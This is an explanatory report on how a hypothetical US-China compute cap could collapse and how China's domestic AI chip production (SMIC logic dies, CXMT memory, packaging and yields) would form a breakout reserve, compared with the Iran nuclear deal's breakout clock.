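# China's domestic AI chip production as a breakout reserve under a compute cap

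## Compute caps and how an AI chip is made

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that states or companies may devote to artificial intelligence. Researchers who fear the consequences of very capable AI have proposed such caps because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors can find and count chips more easily than they can follow research. The United States and China have no such agreement. China makes its own AI accelerators (chips designed mainly for AI arithmetic), chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. If the two countries agreed to a cap and it then collapsed, the chips, parts and factories China held at that point would form a breakout reserve, a stock it could turn into additional computing power. The reserve's size would depend on what the cap had restricted and on which steps of chipmaking China can do domestically.

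### What a cap would limit

Most proposals start with the training run, the long computation that produces a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so this strict limit would have banned the training of a model that is now far behind the frontier.

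A cap can also restrict the chips that anyone holds. The same draft forbids clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, where one H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 is rated at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on cluster size allows small unmonitored runs but makes a forbidden run very slow.

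Finally, a cap can restrict chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. Only two included production caps, one of them the draft by Scher and colleagues.

If a compute cap collapses, the most important factor is whether it let the chip factories keep running. A *use cap* limits what chips may do but not their production, while a *production cap* limits or halts the making of AI chips. A fixed national ceiling on chips held would fall between the two, since a country at its ceiling would have to export, store or scrap any further chips its factories made. Under a use cap, the number of chips in China would keep rising for as long as the agreement lasted. Monitors could watch what those chips did, but if China chose breakout, meaning open expansion beyond the limit, it could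 use all of them immediately.

### Why the United States and China, and what they have agreed

A compute cap would not hold for long without both the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They guess that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years. These are rough judgments from 2025, but it is hard to dispute that a joint pause would last longer than an American one.

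Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors could track every new accelerator because so few companies can make the parts. They name Taiwan's TSMC for logic and packaging, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced lithography machines. Their list leaves out a second, smaller supply chain inside China. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, the research group Epoch AI reports that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's logic, and that two other Chinese firms, CXMT and XMC, have begun to expand production of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But inspectors could not monitor this supply chain from Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, so they would need China's consent to work inside the country.

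No compute cap was in force in early December 2026, and the US and China had announced only much more modest measures. After President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in late September, the White House published a fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would count. China's State Council confirmed both measures in nearly the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes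 the plan as including no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement limits one use of AI but does not cap computing power. On the same day, Trump told Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A compute cap is therefore hypothetical, as is any account of its collapse.

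### From wafer to server

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, as Nvidia designs its own, and both companies then rely on a chain of manufacturers.

The first step is making the logic wafer. A fab, the factory that makes chips, uses light to print circuits on a disc of silicon, layer by layer. TSMC does this for Nvidia and SMIC does it for Huawei. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which draws very fine lines in one pass. SMIC has only the older deep ultraviolet machines (DUV), so it gets finer lines by multi-patterning, which splits one intricate pattern into several coarser ones and exposes them in turn. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that SMIC reached 7nm production this way in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible. The extra passes slow the fab down and add chances for error, and there is a limit to how fine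 they can make the circuits. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against roughly 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

The fab's customer wants the logic dies, the rectangles on the wafer that do the calculating. Some of them always fail. The share that works, called the yield, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei appears to have made its dies smaller for this reason. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400.

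Memory is made on different wafers in different fabs. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by thinning dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacking eight or more of them and connecting the layers vertically. HBM delivers data far faster than memory elsewhere on a circuit board. Stacking is difficult in its own right, since one bad layer or joint can ruin the stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia. In China, the suppliers are CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC. Epoch AI regards HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

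Packaging combines logic dies and HBM stacks by setting them side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, so that data travels only a very short distance. TSMC packages Nvidia's Blackwell generation this way, joining two large logic dies to eight HBM stacks. China's packaging industry includes JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET founded together. A failure at this stage is costly because it wastes both good logic dies and good memory.

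Machines probe the dies while they are still on the wafer, to avoid packaging defective ones, and then test the finished packages under load. Specialist Taiwanese firms such as King Yuan Electronics do much of this testing for Nvidia, and the Chinese packaging houses generally sell testing along with assembly.

The last step is assembling the chips into servers. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build Nvidia's racks, in which 72 GPUs work as one unit. Huawei sells complete systems under its own name. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and the company planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026.

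The scarcest part limits how many accelerators can be finished. A country with logic dies for 100 accelerators and memory for 40 can finish only 40, and the spare dies go into storage. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. This delay affects breakout time, the interval between a decision to expand and the computing power it yields. Accelerators described as "Chinese-made" may also contain foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of Huawei's production up to 2026 used foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and China can't simply make more of them.

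### The H100-equivalent

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. This threefold lead understates the gap in computing power because the American chips are faster, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents with total processing performance, a measure also used in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives 8,000. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion, which gives 16,000, so one Ascend 950 counts as half an H100-equivalent. Multiplying by the bits offsets the speed gained by using numbers with fewer bits, so the Ascend still scores 8,000 at four bits, where it runs twice as fast.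 The same calculation puts Nvidia's B300, which performs 13,500 trillion four-bit operations a second, at about 3.4 H100-equivalents.

Even this depends on conventions. CSIS credits an H100 with 4,000 trillion operations a second, double the figure above, because it uses a speed that Nvidia also quotes, for data in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. A treaty that counted computing power would have to settle such details in its text.

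The larger weakness of H100-equivalents is that they measure only arithmetic, while a chip's speed also depends on how fast it reads memory. Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic and therefore the same H100-equivalent, but the 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4. When a language model writes an answer, the chip must reread the model's weights for every step. If the weights fill 80 gigabytes, the 950PR can make at most 20 passes a second and the 950DT 50. The difference matters much less when the model reads a long prompt, which needs more arithmetic per byte.

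Networking is also missing. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle when data arrives late. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but distant chips in its 8,192-chip system share links that may be congested. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip racks has full bandwidth to every other chip in the rack.

Huawei's software platform, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to using Nvidia chips.

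Epoch AI concludes that Ascend chips probably deliver less performance in practice than their rating in H100-equivalents. That seems right for training, but the rating can understate their performance when running finished models, since the 950DT has half the arithmetic throughput of an H100 but comparable memory bandwidth.

### The export controls, by date

American controls have shaped this industry in two ways. Rules on finished chips push Chinese buyers towards domestic ones, and rules on tools and memory limit how many of those China can make. The main steps are these:

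- 2019: Under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew the licence that ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. ASML is the only company that sells them, and Chinese fabs have had to work with DUV ever since.
- September 2020: A US rule stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. Huawei turned to SMIC.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department required licences for the most powerful AI chips, including the H100, and for tools bound for Chinese fabs that make advanced logic or memory. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips.
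- October 2023: Commerce dropped link speed as a test and set its limits by processing performance, which caught the A800 and H800. It also widened the controls on DUV machines. Japan and the Netherlands had brought in equipment controls of their own that summer.
- December 2024: Commerce restricted HBM for the first time and added more tools and about 140 companies to its lists. Chinese firms had seen it coming. By Epoch AI's count they had built up more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the rule took effect.
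- January 2025: After TSMC's dies had turned up in Huawei's accelerators, Commerce told foundries to presume that an advanced logic die is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packager vouches for it.
- November 2026: Commerce tightened the rules on advanced chips again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, remained the best chip that China could buy under licence, Bessent said in the interview that AsiaOne reported. He also said that Chinese orders for it were few, because the country was trying to build up its own chips.

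## What counts as a breakout reserve

Breakout happens in the open, after a state has left the agreement or the agreement has collapsed. For example, it would be breakout if Huawei openly started connecting stored accelerators the day after a compute cap ended. In secret cheating, the state stays in the agreement and conceals what it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to detect such cheating, including physical inspections, cameras in data centres and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors can use these methods to learn how many chips a country has, but the methods can't stop a state that no longer minds being detected.

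*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, uses "breakout" more broadly, to include secret advances. The narrower meaning, which covers only open breakouts, is more useful for Chinese chipmaking, because an open breakout can rely on declared factories.

A breakout reserve includes only what a state already holds when the cap collapses. A fab that China planned and equipped only after the collapse would be part of ordinary catch-up, which is a longer process. Analysts expect China's memory makers to keep expanding until 2030 with or without a cap.

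### The Iran deal and its one-year clock

Breakout time needs a stated end point, either an amount of computing power or a level of capability. The measure comes from the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, where the end point was enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

Shortly before the 2015 deal, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calculated how quickly Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. One bomb takes about 27 kg of uranium enriched above 90%. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and one of Iran's first-generation centrifuges supplied at most about one unit a year. Iran was running some 9,000 of them, so it needed 5,000 ÷ 9,000 of a year, or six to seven months.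 Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5%, it needed only three months. Another 9,000 centrifuges stood idle, and switching those on too would have cut the time to four to six weeks.

The deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), therefore limited both the machines and the stock. Iran agreed to enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. It also agreed for fifteen years to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, enriched to at most 3.67%. It had previously held about 12,000 kg and 19,000 centrifuges, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). By Heinonen's arithmetic, breakout from natural uranium with 5,060 centrifuges takes almost exactly a year, which was the American target. The negotiators had instructions to push breakout time to one year and keep it there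 for a decade or more.

The year was meant to give other countries time to react, according to Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Heinonen divided breakout time into detection time and action time. If Iran broke the limits openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to respond formally. If Iran concealed the work, collecting and analysing samples could take three months or more.

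The Iran breakout clock covered only the time Iran would need to get enough uranium for a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that building the weapon would take at least several more months. The calculation also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although American intelligence long thought a secret route more likely. One State Department official defended the clock to the Congressional Research Service mainly as a way to structure the talks and explain the result.

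President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. By March 2022, the US estimate of Iran's breakout time had fallen to as little as a week. State Department officials said that going back to the agreed limits would no longer restore the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges in the meantime. Iran would keep that knowledge even if a new agreement put the machines back into storage.

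### Carrying the clock over to AI

A proposal published in September 2026 uses the same design for an AI pause. It would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from there to dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The period is that long because AI progress is hard to predict, and if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, there would still be time to act. Regulators could lengthen this period by permitting weaker models or fewer chips.

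The comparison with Iran fails in several ways. Iran had no bomb in 2015 and could sell or dilute its surplus uranium, whereas AI chips already exist in large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. For chips already in working data centres, breakout time is close to zero.

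AI also speeds up its own development, because a more capable model helps researchers build the next one. A stock of enriched uranium shortens the remaining work but doesn't make the centrifuges spin faster. Gan's model assumes that, with the same chips, research runs ten times as fast once AI surpasses human scientists in every field as it did when AI first automated machine-learning engineering. This feedback makes the breakout time to a given level of capability much harder to estimate than the breakout time to a given number of H100-equivalents, which depends on stocks and factories.

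Finally, a fab that makes AI chips can also make other goods. Heinonen considered a plan to use some Iranian centrifuges for medical and industrial isotopes. He thought machines that had enriched xenon could return to uranium fairly easily, while zinc or molybdenum would contaminate them and make a return harder. Chipmaking has no comparable barrier. The tools that print phone processors can print Ascend dies afterwards, and sealing them would also stop China from making phone processors.

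### Four parts, by speed of use

Finished accelerators are the part of the reserve that China could use soonest. They include chips that the cap kept idle and chips that it confined to permitted work. China could start a forbidden training run almost at once on accelerators already installed in powered data centres, but those in storage would first need a building, electricity and a network. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site allows twelve. Putting a large stock of stored accelerators to use could therefore take months, unless China had spare data centres.

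Stocks of logic dies, memory stacks and half-finished packages also count as a breakout reserve, and a cap that counted only finished accelerators would miss them. In the methodology for its data on chip components, Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting up a logic wafer for Nvidia's chips takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. Chinese firms may well be slower. These stocks can be as valuable as the finished chips. In its January 2026 accounts, Nvidia valued its unfinished products at $8.8 billion, the same as its finished ones, and its raw materials at another $3.8 billion.

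Existing production lines would take longer than a stockpile to supply AI chips, because the chips have to start as blank wafers. SMIC could move lines from phone processors to Ascend dies, and CXMT could move some of its ordinary memory production to HBM. Epoch AI puts the lag from memory wafer to accelerator at five months, so a switch in January would yield its first accelerators in June. Unlike a stockpile, the lines would then keep adding chips every month.

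The slowest part of the reserve is tools and shells, meaning stored chipmaking machines and factory buildings that lack a full set of them. Engineers must install and tune the machines and get a working process running before they can start the first useful wafer, which then takes months to make.

The parts of the reserve become available at very different times, so any estimate of its size needs a deadline. Adding crated machines to finished chips without one is close to meaningless, because a reserve that is small after three months can be much larger after two years.

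### The output formula

For a given model of accelerator, monthly output depends on three quantities: how many accelerators the good logic dies could supply, how many the good memory stacks could supply, and how many the packaging lines can take. The smallest of these sets the number that enter packaging. Multiplying by the packaging yield gives the number that work, and they emerge after the manufacturing time. In symbols:

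A(t + τ) = y × min( L(t) ÷ d, M(t) ÷ s, P(t) )

- A is the number of working accelerators that come out in a month.
- L is the number of good logic dies available, and d is the number each accelerator needs.
- M is the number of good memory stacks available, and s is the number each accelerator needs.
- P is the number of accelerators that the packaging lines can take in a month.
- y is the packaging yield.
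- τ is the manufacturing time, which is roughly two to three months if the dies and stacks already exist and about five if they start as wafers.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT needs two logic dies and four memory stacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one month China has 200,000 good dies, 240,000 good stacks and packaging lines for 80,000 accelerators. The dies are enough for 100,000 accelerators but the memory is enough for only 60,000, so 60,000 enter packaging. At a packaging yield of 80%, which Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, 48,000 work. The 12,000 failures waste 24,000 dies and 48,000 stacks. Because memory limits production, more dies would not raise output, but doubling the memory would raise it to 64,000, the most the packaging lines could produce at that yield.

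Parts also have to be compatible. Much of the Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled comes in 16-gigabyte stacks, which fit the older 910C, but the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 needs 24-gigabyte stacks. An analyst therefore has to run the formula separately for each chip model, without counting the same die or packaging slot twice.

### Four borderline cases

Finished Ascend chips under seal count toward the reserve at full value, because China could break a seal in minutes. Scher and colleagues suggest that new AI chips could carry hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries, so that the others could disable the chips of a country that left the agreement. Chips with working locks would count only if China could defeat the locks. That is a real possibility with Ascends, since the locks would have to withstand attack by the company that designed the chips.

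Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* describes phone processors and AI chips competing for SMIC's capacity on the same family of processes. A smartphone line on those processes therefore counts as part of the reserve, but it could make far fewer AI accelerators than phone processors. Epoch AI uses the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of the dies work. At the same defect density, only about 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work. Each Ascend also needs two of these larger dies, so SMIC would give up roughly a dozen working phone processors per accelerator. Switching the line to AI chips would raise only L in the formula, so it would add no accelerators while memory was the bottleneck.

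*Logic dies without memory* add nothing to output by themselves, but they are worth counting in a separate column because each new set of memory stacks could turn two of them into an accelerator. A surplus of these dies is realistic, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 to stop being the bottleneck. Huawei could also put some of the surplus into the 950PR, whose slower memory is easier to get.

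Crated lithography machines closely resemble the surplus centrifuges that Iran put into storage under IAEA monitoring. Dissent's *The Iran Deal Explained* notes that inspectors would see at once if Iran took the centrifuges out, and that Iran would then need considerable time to connect them into working groups. A lithography machine is even less useful on its own, because a production line also needs tools that etch, deposit and inspect each layer. If China has the rest of the line, crated machines count towards a reserve with a deadline of some years, but they contribute nothing in the first months.

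### The argument for worry

The case for treating this reserve as a danger to a compute cap rests on five premises:

1. A compute cap can fail suddenly.
2. China's chipmaking capacity lies beyond the reach of foreign governments.
3. That capacity survives while the cap is in force.
4. China can convert it into computing power faster than other states can respond.
5. The result is large enough to matter.

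Sudden failure is plausible, since a single announcement in 2018 ended American participation in the Iran deal. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly set out how a single state may leave, and that none named a condition that would end the whole treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve, during which the departing state would remove its large chip clusters under supervision. If the state complied, most of its finished chips would be gone before it was free to use them, and the premise of sudden failure would not hold for this fastest part of the reserve. But the clause needs the cooperation of a state that has already decided to leave. Even so, a sudden legal collapse need not bring a sudden breakout. Inspectors first confirmed that Iran had exceeded its limits in July 2019,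 fourteen months after Trump's announcement.

No outside government can cut off SMIC's output as Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. But running fabs consume spare parts and materials, and China still buys important machines abroad. Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking dies includes Japanese grinders, Austrian and Dutch bonding machines and American inspection equipment. Evidence that Chinese lines would stop within a few months of losing foreign parts and servicing would refute the premise that new production is beyond foreign reach, but the premise would still hold for finished accelerators.

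A cap on compute use would leave China's chip production capacity intact. Under a production cap, inspectors would have to verify that China had closed its production lines and dismantled the tools or sent them abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could enforce a halt, because so few fabs exist and a secret one could not yet make frontier chips. A halt would eliminate the reserve only if it removed the tools. Iran's stored centrifuges survived its nuclear deal, and a mothballed fab with its engineers still nearby would similarly survive a cap.

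Gan's model is relevant to whether a country could complete conversion before others respond. It considers a country six months behind a leader that has paused. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up by advancing in secret. That falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The time shrinks because the model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If a production cap froze the stock of chips, the catch-up time in the model would stay constant, which is a strong argument for limiting production.

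These figures depend on assumed inputs and describe a secret advance. Other states would detect an open breakout almost immediately and could end their own restraint the same day, and the United States has far more chips to release. Even in Gan's main example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader does not reach the final milestone first, because the leader's research is much faster once it restarts. The premise would fail if the United States could bring its idle chips back into use before China's added computing power made a difference. The premise is most plausible for finished Ascends in working data centres and least plausible for chips that haven't been unpacked.

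Whether a reserve is large enough to matter depends on what it is measured against. About 390 H100-equivalents running at half their rated speed would take less than a month to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. On paper, fewer than 800 Ascend 950s would provide that much computing power, so almost any reserve is large enough by that standard. If the concern is the balance of power between China and the United States, the reserve should be compared with the computing power the United States could add over the same months. The premise is wrong if the reserve is only a few per cent of that.

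## Logic dies: SMIC's 7nm-class capacity and yields

The number of good logic dies available each month (L in the output formula) depends on how many wafers SMIC starts, how many dies fit on each wafer and what share of those dies work. SMIC doesn't describe any of its plants as "advanced", according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a republished Nikkei Asia report. Most figures therefore come from banks, analysts and anonymous sources, and their capacity estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

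### Fine patterns from coarse light

DUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), and EUV machines use 13.5 nm. In one exposure, a DUV machine can print lines that repeat about every 80 nm, but SMIC's newest process needs much finer lines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and found that the wires in its lowest layer repeat every 32.5 nm (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

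SMIC makes 7nm-class features mainly with self-aligned patterning. The fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, so the pattern is twice as fine, and a second round makes it four times as fine. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins of its transistors (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) in two rounds, starting with lines 128 nm apart and ending with fins about 32 nm apart. The lowest wiring layer also needs two rounds, and the next two layers need one. From the fifth layer up, the wires are coarse enough for a single exposure.

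This technique produces only long parallel lines. The fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires, and each exposure must line up with the pattern underneath.

Every extra exposure takes time on a lithography machine. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, the same machine can process only a third as many wafers for that layer. The extra coating and etching steps tie up other machines too.

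Alignment also becomes harder. The wires in N+3's lowest layer are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, with gaps of roughly 10 nm between them. A 3 nm misplacement would hardly matter in a pattern that repeats every 80 nm, but it takes up almost a third of such a gap. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that these placement errors grow as multi-patterning becomes more aggressive.

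Finally, small losses compound across manufacturing steps. If 40 additional steps each spoiled 0.5% of the dies, together they would spoil 18%. An analyst at the chip-analysis company TechInsights, quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expects significant yield problems on N+3 for this reason, particularly in the tightly spaced metal layers.

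TSMC reaches nearly the same density on its N6 process with less effort. N6's lowest wires have a pitch of about 40 nm, which requires only one round of doubling, and TSMC can use EUV to simplify the most difficult layers.

### From N+2 to N+4

By 2022 SMIC was shipping 7nm chips made on a process called N+1. Its successor, N+2, first appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S phone processor and is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. N+3 followed in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030. Its basic circuit cells are 9.5% smaller in both height and width than those of N+2, which alone raises density by about 22%. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the Ascend 950 and its 2027 successor, the 960, on N+3.

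Observers disagree about whether N+3 is a 7nm or a 5nm process. Nikkei's sources describe it as an enhanced 7nm process meant to perform like 5nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology that is considerably less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Process names no longer correspond to any physical dimension, so density is a better guide. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process. TSMC's N5 has about 138 million by the same measure. N+3 is therefore slightly denser than the best of the 7nm generation but about 18% less dense than N5, so "7nm-class" seems the fairer label.

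A single measurement can give a misleading picture of how advanced SMIC's process is. N+3's lowest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop chips, even though Intel's process is far more advanced. But the Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20% faster at integer arithmetic. Part of that difference comes from Apple's better designs.

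The label given to N+3 hardly matters for the size of a breakout reserve, because an Ascend 950's rating in H100-equivalents already reflects what the process can do. The remaining uncertainty is how many working dies SMIC can make.

The next step, N+4, would raise density by about 20%, to roughly 138 million. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to be the first Ascend chip to use it, in late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 would require the two-round process for at least one more wiring layer and would be a harder transition than N+2 to N+3. A country that wanted the most computing power within a year or two of a collapse would probably do better to run N+3 at full volume than to wait for N+4.

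### Wafer capacity

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called the estimate conservative.

Nikkei's figure is much lower. Two people cited in its February 2026 report put the whole country's output of such chips at less than 20,000 wafers, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). They said China aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. One of them mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030, which would require lithography machines that China can neither buy nor yet make in such numbers.

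Some of the gap may come from what each source counts. SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, while Nikkei's sources described output, and a fab can own machines that it cannot yet use. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key tools before the supporting equipment and might not be able to form production lines with them that year. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes him and cites the bank UBS, which estimated China's "advanced" capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and reported a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware takes "advanced" to include 28nm and 22nm chips. If so, the UBS figure supports Nikkei, because 7nm lines would make up only part of the total.

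The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce (2025). Doubling Nikkei's figure would give at most 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, still well below SemiAnalysis' 60,000. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, could add several thousand more, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction, Ahmad and Wagner report, so the ability to make these dies no longer depends on one company. Huawei's own fabs could also contribute, but their output is even harder to establish.

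A range of 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month is reasonable for 2026. The lower half looks more likely, since Nikkei's figure is more recent and comes from people briefed on actual production.

### Yield estimates

Published yields for SMIC's large dies run from 20% to 50%, and forecasts go higher. In November 2024, Reuters reported yields of about 20% for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% for the older 910B, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). The 910C combines two dies like the one in the 910B, so the two figures may describe the same process. If half of the dies work, both dies will work in a quarter of random pairs, which is close to the 20% reported for the 910C.

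The investment bank Morgan Stanley was more pessimistic about the 910B's yield in 2025, which it put at 30%, but more optimistic about later years, forecasting 70% by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. SMIC makes dies on N+2 for Cambricon, Huawei's main domestic rival, and Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for the largest of them. Tom's Hardware points out that the failures may include dies that work but miss their speed or voltage targets, and that Cambricon could sell some of those as slower products.

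The evidence for N+3 is thinner. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) describes N+2 as the most stable of SMIC's advanced processes and puts yields for N+3 and N+4 at around 20%. It doesn't give a die size, and its N+4 figure is unlikely to describe volume production, since Ahmad and Wagner still treated that process as theoretical six months later.

Equipment problems lower SMIC's yields, as does multi-patterning. SMIC has struggled to get spare parts, and foreign suppliers have been reluctant to service its machines, which led to more breakdowns and more defective chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. TrendForce adds that the switch to Chinese tools and components has made production less stable. Both problems could get worse if the agreement's collapse led to tighter sanctions.

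### From wafers to accelerators

These yields are hard to compare because they refer to dies of different sizes. A simple model makes the conversion possible. If defects fall at random across the wafer and any defect ruins a die, the yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre.

The phone die in Epoch AI's example (1.37 cm², 70% yield) implies a defect density D of 0.357 ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, an Ascend 950 die of about 400 mm² would have a yield of e^(−4 × 0.26), or 35%. A die of 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would have a yield of 12%.

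A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing by 400 gives 177 dies, but some of those would hang over the edge. The usual correction leaves about 143 whole ones. The rest is multiplication:

- 143 dies × 35% = about 50 good dies per wafer
- 50 good dies ÷ 2 per accelerator = logic for about 25 accelerators per wafer
- 25 × 20,000 wafers = logic for about 500,000 accelerators a month

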